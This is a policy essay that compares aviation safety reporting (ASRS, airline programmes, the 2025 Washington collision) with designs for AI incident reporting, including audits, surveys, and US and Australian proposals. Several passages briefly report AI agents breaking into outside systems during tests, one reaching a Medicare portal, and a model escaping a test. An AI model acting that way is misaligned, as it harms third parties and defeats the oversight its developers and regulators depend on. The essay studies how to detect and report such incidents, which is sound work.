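An alert is only an allegation, and the organisation that receives it has to investigate, because NASA's analysts may check the story only with the reporter and NASA can't order a repair. NASA and Reynard both acknowledge that nobody can count the crashes the system has prevented.

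### Discovering hazards and measuring rates

The number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is.

| Year | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, then rose by 62% in three years. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says NASA regarded the rise as a good sign. Publicity can also increase reporting. In 2006 a crew in Kentucky tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and the crash killed 49 people. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway then jumped, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. This was probably because pilots had become more willing to report the mistake, rather than more likely to make it.

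The FAA warns that people generally should not use ASRS reports to determine trends or how incidents are distributed. Some people have never heard of the system, others see no reason to report, and some file mainly to protect themselves. But the FAA also says the reports can be very effective for identifying hazards.

A short calculation shows why both statements are true. Suppose a confusing chart causes 200 errors a year and each pilot who makes the error has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that NASA receives at least one report is

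1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 98%.

If a confusing chart causes 200 errors and pilots report about 2% of such errors, NASA will receive four reports on average. It will almost certainly receive at least one, and one clear report may be enough to get the chart corrected. But NASA would also receive four reports on average if the chart caused only eight errors and pilots reported half of them. The reports show that the chart is confusing, but not whether it caused eight errors or 200.

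Selection bias therefore matters much less when the aim is to discover a hazard. An unrepresentative group of reporters will distort an average, but can still describe a faulty chart accurately. A hazard will still go undiscovered if the people who encounter it don't notice it or never report it.

NASA also tried to measure how often safety events occur. Starting in 2001, its contractors telephoned a random sample of airline pilots and asked how much they had flown and how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures. The answers about flying gave the survey a denominator for calculating event rates, which ASRS lacks. But NASA stopped collecting data in 2004 and never fully analysed the answers.

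GAO called the survey a successful proof of concept, although it found problems with the sample and noted that several pilots might report the same event. A National Academies committee went further and recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates. Random sampling solves the problem of self-selection, but a survey still needs good questions and careful analysis.

### Airline programmes and the Washington collision

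Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), their own version of NASA's ASRS. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement and appoint a joint committee to review reports from staff. If the committee accepts a report, it normally responds with measures such as extra training instead of punishment. Unlike ASRS, ASAP involves the employer, so it can also protect staff from discipline at work.

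Airlines also analyse recordings from routine flights, which can reveal an unstable landing that the crew never reported. FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using these recordings for enforcement, except in cases of crime or deliberate misconduct. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme combines airlines' reports and flight data with other sources, so one airline can learn from problems at another.

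A collision in Washington showed how much such a system can miss. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter hit a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, later compared pilots' reports with measured data. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave these figures for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes, though the alarm figures include alarms set off by any aircraft.

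| Measure | Monthly average |
|---|---|
| Close calls that pilots reported through ASAP, 2020–2024 | About 1.5 |
| Aircraft within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes, 2018–2025 | 5.6 |
| Alarms telling airline crews how to avoid a collision, 2023–2025 | About 15 |
| Aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | 390 |

The reports equal about a quarter of the encounters within 500 feet but less than half a percent of those in the last row. Neither figure is a true reporting rate, because the measures cover different events and pilots could also report elsewhere. Analysts can calculate an encounter rate from position data if they choose a definition of an encounter and count the flights. ASIS International reported NTSB figures showing 85 especially close encounters in 944,179 flights, or about 9 per 100,000.

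Pilots and controllers had nevertheless reported the hazard, describing helicopters flying too high, poor communication and the problems of having one controller handle both helicopters and planes. Some evidence suggests that staff at the airport's control tower used such reports to identify a hotspot where the aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but met resistance within the FAA. The FAA also had position data showing frequent close encounters but failed to recognise the danger, so better measurement alone wouldn't have been enough.

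The Army, the most important missing participant, didn't take part in ASIAS and made little use of voluntary reporting. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the Army's own records showed no near misses around the airport. The Army also didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it couldn't see how often they exceeded altitude limits. Another helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners.

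### Compulsory notification and investigation

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of every accident and certain serious incidents. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, these incidents include some collision alarms, such as those a crew flying under instrument rules must follow to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Controllers also have reporting duties. In the European Union, airlines and other aviation organisations must also report less serious occurrences, and a separate system covers accident investigation.

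Reynard argues that compulsory systems may collect more reports, but that volunteers supply better ones because they want someone to solve the problem. He offers no figures for this, and as the system's director he had an interest in the answer. But his explanation of why investigators need incident reports is persuasive. Accidents are rare, the pilots often die, and survivors may fear being sued. Near misses are much more common, and the people involved can explain what they were thinking.

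Investigators use these accounts. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA searched its database 34 times for the NTSB, including once for incidents on the ground at New York's JFK airport. Investigations, in turn, establish facts that NASA cannot verify and show the industry which warnings it should have acted on. For example, the TWA investigation made United's earlier near miss widely known.

AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* discusses an FAA scheme that offers leniency to companies that disclose their own violations. The scheme doesn't give manufacturers immunity for failing to file a required defect report.

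### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several researchers want AI companies to copy parts of this system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recommends anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on ASRS and independent investigations like the NTSB's. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and create independent investigators. It warns that without separate institutions, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. OpenAI could limit what outsiders examined after the Hugging Face hack, whereas the NTSB has a legal mandate to establish the cause of a crash.

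The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report is harder to copy, because AI engineers have no licence to protect. An engineer who reports a dangerous experiment is more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing secrets. A regulator's waiver wouldn't help with either. ASAP is a closer model, since the employer has to agree to the protection.

A regulator could offer immunity to the company instead, but immunity is valuable only if the company expects a penalty. The FAA can ground an airline. California can fine developers under SB 53, but none of the summer's AI agent incidents clearly met the law's reporting threshold. The European Commission could offer more valuable immunity because it can impose much larger fines. Proposed safe harbours for AI developers also have to address private lawsuits, which a regulator's promise may not prevent.

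Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety because they use the same airports and often the same aircraft, and a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether. AI developers share some of this interest, since one company's accident can bring new rules for all of them. But a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can easily switch to another. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls incident sharing a collective action problem, because a developer risks its reputation by disclosing and can't be sure that competitors will disclose too. It suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party.

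Anonymity would be difficult with so few leading developers. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by deleting a name and an airline. If a report described an unreleased model that had broken into another company's systems during a test, people in the industry might quickly guess who had sent it. A third party could combine several cases before publishing them, but this would delay the warning and might remove technical details other developers need.

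Another objection is that AI incidents are too varied. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database inspired by aviation, notes that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI can be used anywhere. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack investigators like aviation's. This is a good reason not to expect one database to work equally well for biased recruitment software and runaway agents. But the agent incidents of 2026 had a lot in common. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models that broke into outside systems during tests, so a quick warning from one could have helped the others check their own test environments.

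Aviation also has records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as radar tracks and flight recorders. The nearest AI equivalents are activity logs, which companies usually control. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that governments require companies to keep key incident data and share them with investigators. Investigators could then use an engineer's confidential report to decide which logs to examine, and the logs could help them work out how often the same failure had occurred.

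## Ways to combine the two channels and correct for missing companies

Voluntary reports are good for finding hazards but bad for measuring how common those hazards are. A government can therefore require every company to report a few facts and let companies, employees and users volunteer the rest. It can also audit a small random sample of the companies that volunteer nothing, to estimate what that whole group would have reported.

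### A compulsory core with a voluntary channel around it

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University propose combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a similar system, which they call adverse event reporting, a term from medicine. AI developers would have to report severe, narrowly defined incidents, such as security breaches, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms.

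Four of the 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues list already combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. The FDA, for example, requires drug manufacturers to report serious side effects and also accepts reports from doctors and patients. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, argues that governments could build such a system in stages without a large new agency.

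The best argument for this design is that a compulsory core covers every developer, while volunteers add near-misses and details that no official thought to ask about. Keeping the compulsory list short also prevents serious reports from getting lost among trivial ones. Incident reporting needs compulsion most, because companies have made less progress on it voluntarily. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' recent progress on sharing usage information as significant, but their progress on reporting incidents as only moderate, and other companies' as limited. The core would still need some usage figures to show how frequent incidents are relative to use.

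Voluntary reports can't supply the totals, as the reporting of drug side effects illustrates. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that 94% went unreported in the median study, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82% to 98%. If a regulator has 1,000 reports about a drug, the true number of cases is about 16,700 if 94% go unreported (1,000 / 0.06), but 5,600 at 82% and 50,000 at 98%, so a drug with 1,000 reports could be causing more harm than one with 5,000.

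Reporting of faulty medical devices was even worse. In 1986 GAO found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. This requirement can't produce a complete count either, because a nurse may not realise that a device was at fault.

Even so, a few reports can be enough to start an investigation. By July 1999, an American database that accepts reports from doctors and parents had received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers then estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000 by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated babies, which required medical records that existed whether or not anyone had filed a report. Developers'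 logs could similarly be used to measure AI hazards that reports reveal.

The main weakness is the boundary between the two channels. A company with an embarrassing incident will argue that the incident falls just below the reporting threshold, and then decline to disclose it voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues advise starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, which is sensible for a new office but could repeat California's experience with the Hugging Face hack. A definition can be narrow without requiring deaths or huge losses. For instance, it could cover any case in which an agent breaks into an outsider's systems. Gailmard and colleagues also recommend reviewing the definition regularly, as California has done with its data breach law, amending it several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data.

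*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of what developers could report, including usage statistics, near-misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguard failures. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details about development and use. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves.

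This rule of reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but the most advanced developer, whose reports matter most, may have little to learn from its competitors and therefore the least incentive to join. The rule also withholds warnings from developers that stay out, even though sharing those warnings would make the public safer. A government could reserve the detailed technical reports for contributors and send urgent warnings to all developers.

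Those who report through the voluntary channel also need protection from punishment, as in aviation, and the channel needs some limit on what it accepts. Independent Australia published a proposal for a near-miss register that would leave out minor errors and accept events that reveal a recurring fault, affect many people or threaten an important right. One example is a government system that wrongly flags hundreds of legitimate applications before staff step in.

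### Voluntary requests backed by a threat

A government can ask companies to disclose information voluntarily and announce what it will do if they refuse. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed this kind of bargain over pollution in 1998. In their model, a company accepts a voluntary target if meeting it would cost less than complying with the law it otherwise expects, so companies agree to less when the threat is weak.

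With several developers, it also matters whom the threat is aimed at. Suppose answering a request costs each of ten developers 2 units, a new law would cost each 10, and each refusal raises the chance of a law by 10 percentage points. A developer that refuses saves 2 and adds only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to its own expected costs. All ten therefore refuse, the law becomes certain, and each pays 10 instead of 2.

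Now suppose the government threatens only the companies that refuse, and each of them faces a 60% chance of a compulsory request that costs 5 to answer. Refusing then has an expected cost of 3, so every developer answers voluntarily. The European Commission came close to this design with its copyright letters, sending formal questions to companies that had ignored informal ones.

The advantage is speed, because most companies answer without a legal fight and officials can reword a bad question in a week. But the threat of compulsion works only if the government already has the power to compel answers, or could plausibly get it soon. An American agency that planned to question ten or more companies would lose much of the speed, because even a voluntary request would need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. If the agency sought clearance for the voluntary and compulsory versions together,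 it could send compulsory requests as soon as the voluntary deadline passed.

A company that answers only to avoid something worse will probably give as little as it can. The government therefore needs to specify the figures it wants and say that it will treat a blank answer as a refusal.

### Compulsory surveys by a statistics office

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics office order businesses, other than small ones, to hand over data they already hold. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. In return, the law restricts how the office can use the data. A separate 2007 act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for staff to disclose identifying information about a person or company without a lawful reason.

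Applied to AI, this model could produce regular figures on how many requests each industry makes, or how much use comes from each region. A developer has less reason to slant its answers when the office receiving them can't fine it or publish its name. The power covers only existing data, so it suits usage figures much better than estimates of harm.

Confidentiality is also the main weakness. If the statistics office noticed that one developer had far more incidents than the rest, it generally couldn't tell the safety regulator which one. It might not be able to publish some totals either. Suppose two companies handle nearly all the requests from hospitals, 100 million and 10 million a month. If the office published the total of 110 million, the smaller company could subtract its own figure and learn its competitor's. Statisticians normally withhold figures like this, and there would be many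 of them in a market with so few large developers.

It makes sense to send usage statistics to the statistics office and serious incidents to a regulator that can act on them. The regulator could then divide its incident counts by the published usage figures.

### Auditing a few silent companies at random

If some companies still don't answer, a government can audit a random sample of them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau described this method in 1946, for surveys that begin by post and follow up with some of the people who didn't reply.

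In the earlier example, four of ten equally large developers reported an average of 2 serious incidents per million users, and the other six stayed silent. Suppose the silent companies' true rates are 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12, which average 7. The regulator doesn't know this. It draws two of the six by lot, audits them and finds rates of 4 and 9, an average of 6.5. Each audited company stands in for three silent ones, so the estimate for all ten is

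0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 4.7.

The true figure is 5, so the audits have removed nearly all of the error. But the regulator was lucky, because the estimate depends on which of the 15 possible pairs it draws.

| Companies audited | Estimate for all ten |
|---|---|
| None (volunteers only) | 2.0 |
| The pair with the lowest rates, 3 and 4 | 2.9 |
| 4 and 9 | 4.7 |
| 6 and 8 | 5.0 |
| The pair with the highest rates, 9 and 12 | 7.1 |

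The estimate averages exactly 5 over all 15 pairs, so the method has no selection bias. Every pair also gives a more accurate estimate than the volunteers alone, but only nine of the 15 estimates are within 1 of the true value.

The regulator would see only the two companies it audited, which makes the uncertainty look even larger. With rates of 4 and 9, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2. Two audits are too few to show reliably how much the silent companies vary, so a standard 95% confidence interval would stretch up to about 20. The average must be at least 2.1, because the incidents already known would put it there even if the four unaudited companies had none. Auditing four of the six instead of two would halve the typical error, and auditing all six would eliminate it.

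With so few developers, random audits are mostly a way to save money for a year or two until the regulator can question everyone. They are more useful for the hundreds of companies that build applications on AI models, where 30 audits could give a fairly precise answer.

The regulator has to choose which companies to audit at random. If it audited the two with the worst press, it might pick those with rates of 9 and 12 and overestimate the average by about 40%. The regulator also needs the legal power to inspect a company it doesn't suspect of anything.

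Companies that report voluntarily need auditing too. If an audit showed that one volunteer had reported a rate of 2 when its logs indicated 3, and the other three had understated their rates by the same amount, the estimate would rise from 4.7 to 5.1. Auditors also miss things, so the US tax authority, which estimates unpaid tax by auditing a random sample of returns, adds an allowance for income its auditors failed to find. An auditor who only checked an AI company's own list of incidents would repeat the company's omissions, so the audit has to include a sample of the underlying logs.

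### Reports from employees and users

Employees can reveal that a company is holding back a study. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and American authorities internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. No one had obtained this research through a questionnaire, and a regulator can't request a specific document without knowing it exists.

California's SB 53 already gives some AI employees whistleblower protection. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would go further by letting a report from a whistleblower or from the company itself trigger a special examination of the company. This would help with both channels, because an employee can point out what a voluntary report omitted or what a compulsory one got wrong. But few employees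 will take the risk, and someone with a grievance may exaggerate, so such a report is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof.

Users see harms that the developer's software didn't detect. They usually can't tell what caused a harm, and an organised campaign could flood a public form with complaints. But if a regulator can match users' reports to the company's, it can estimate how many incidents appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of them are in the next catch.

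Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents, users report 40, and 12 are on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the users' 40 incidents, or 30%. If it reported 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would have gone unreported.

This method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice, dramatic incidents will tend to appear on both lists, and a company may learn of some incidents from its users' complaints. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. A regulator could still use the method to learn that a company's list of 60 incidents is far from complete.

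### Federal proposals

The blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026 would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to report safety incidents promptly, and government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices. Independent verifiers might later take over some of this work, if enough good ones exist. The developer would then choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, so a company that picked a lenient verifier could be exposed if the two verifiers' results differed.

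The most detailed disclosure rules concern the use of AI to do AI research. Companies would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human checks. They would report any major change within four business days. ARI borrowed this timetable from the rules for US-listed companies.

ARI's proposed rules on honesty would also suit post-deployment information. Its blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records, but it would protect a company that corrected its own mistake in good faith and would not punish any company for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection is narrower than aviation's, because the blueprint offers no immunity from lawsuits or for the conduct a report reveals. The blueprint also doesn't cover usage by industry or define a reportable incident, so it would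 fill only part of the gap.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that AI companies need clear federal rules, as carmakers, banks and drug companies do. The group was still promoting its disclosure plan in late October, when DiMolfetta (2026) described it in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* as a way to give Washington a closer look at how AI helps develop new models.

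Several bills and drafts in Congress would also require disclosure:

- A bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make companies publish information about training data, known risks and how they monitor and respond to incidents. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that fully open-source models would be exempt.
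- The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced AI under a civilian-led framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune (2026) that a civilian agency would be easier to see and question than the national security apparatus.

The Transparency Act, like the G7's questionnaire, would let a company describe how it handles incidents without saying how many it had. The exemption for open models is understandable but leaves a large part of the market uncovered.

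Large developers broadly support a federal law, partly because it could replace state laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported in April that companies wanted one set of transparency rules instead of several. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws. If Congress copied those laws' definition of an incident, the Hugging Face hack wouldn't meet the federal threshold either.

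The opposition has several sources. KQED reported in *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) that San Francisco founders and venture capitalists were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues note in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026) that advocates, governments and competitors, including Cohere, have resisted the biggest developers' calls for regulation. Smaller competitors have good reason to worry about rules that the largest companies helped to write.

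Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, criticised the White House's unpublished framework because he thinks secret oversight will be arbitrary and burdensome. Concern about the secrecy extends well beyond free-market groups. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. ARI's plan would also keep companies' filings secret, but it would publish the rules, an annual summary and the least commercially sensitive findings, which answers much of the objection.

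### Australia's plan

Australia moved towards compulsory reporting after an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* made 18 recommendations. One is to consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", among other things, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

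Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that agreeing to consider a duty doesn't create one. But on the same day Albanese announced that AI companies would face "mandatory" safeguards, including a requirement to report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

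Australia's planned law would apply to companies that develop and operate the most advanced models. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* lists rapid incident reports, independent evaluations and security controls during development and deployment. Covering development would avoid Europe's dispute over whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government had set no date for introducing the law, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

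Safety groups support the plan. Good Ancestors, the charity that published *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), backed stronger powers for ministers to respond to threats, including those from AI, in April, months before the government learned of the Medicare incident. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, a journalist's newsletter, cmwlsn (2026) welcomed the inclusion of safety rules for advanced models in the government's September proposals because experts had long asked for them. The government presents the rules as a way to build trust and attract investment. Developers' most likely objection is that they would have to report the same incident to several countries, each with its own form and deadline.

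Another part of the plan could discourage frank reports. The government is considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable precautions against its models causing harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says this would be a world first. A company that promptly reported a runaway agent might then supply the main evidence against itself. Australia could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using the report, while still letting them gather other evidence, and by punishing concealment more severely than the original failure.

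### Staff, storage and small developers

All of these designs need officials who can write good questions and recognise bad answers. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving safety reports needs technical competence, secure systems, the authority to act and independence. Few bodies have all four. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic alone received a $4 billion investment from Amazon. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. State governments usually have even less expertise.

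Using existing agencies would save money. Gailmard and colleagues suggest reporting faults in AI medical devices to the FDA and AI incidents in aviation to NASA's reporting system, with cross-references so that other agencies see the reports relevant to them. No existing agency is an obvious place to report a runaway AI agent that breaks into a website, so a central office would still have to handle those cases.

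A collection of near-miss reports would also be valuable to attackers, because it would describe safeguards that failed. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cybersecurity and biosecurity reports to specialist agencies. Splitting the reports limits what one breach could expose, but makes it harder to notice the same weakness appearing in two places. One compromise is a shared index that lists only the date, the developer and the type of failure, while each agency keeps the technical details on its own secure systems.

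Small developers are the hardest to treat fairly. A company with five employees can't produce the quarterly filings that ARI wants, and most proposals exempt companies that small. But a size threshold can exclude some of the least careful companies, and it could have done so among the companion app companies that Australia questioned.

Sampling can reduce the burden on small developers without ignoring them. Suppose a country has five large developers and 200 small ones. The large developers all report, and their serious incidents total 100. The government draws 20 of the small ones at random, sends them a one-page form and learns of 30 incidents. Each sampled company represents ten, so the estimate for the small developers is 300, and the total is 400. If the government drew a new sample every year, a small developer would fill in the form about once every ten years on average. Britain's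 statistics office spreads the work in a similar way, by limiting how long the smallest businesses stay in its surveys and then exempting them for several years.
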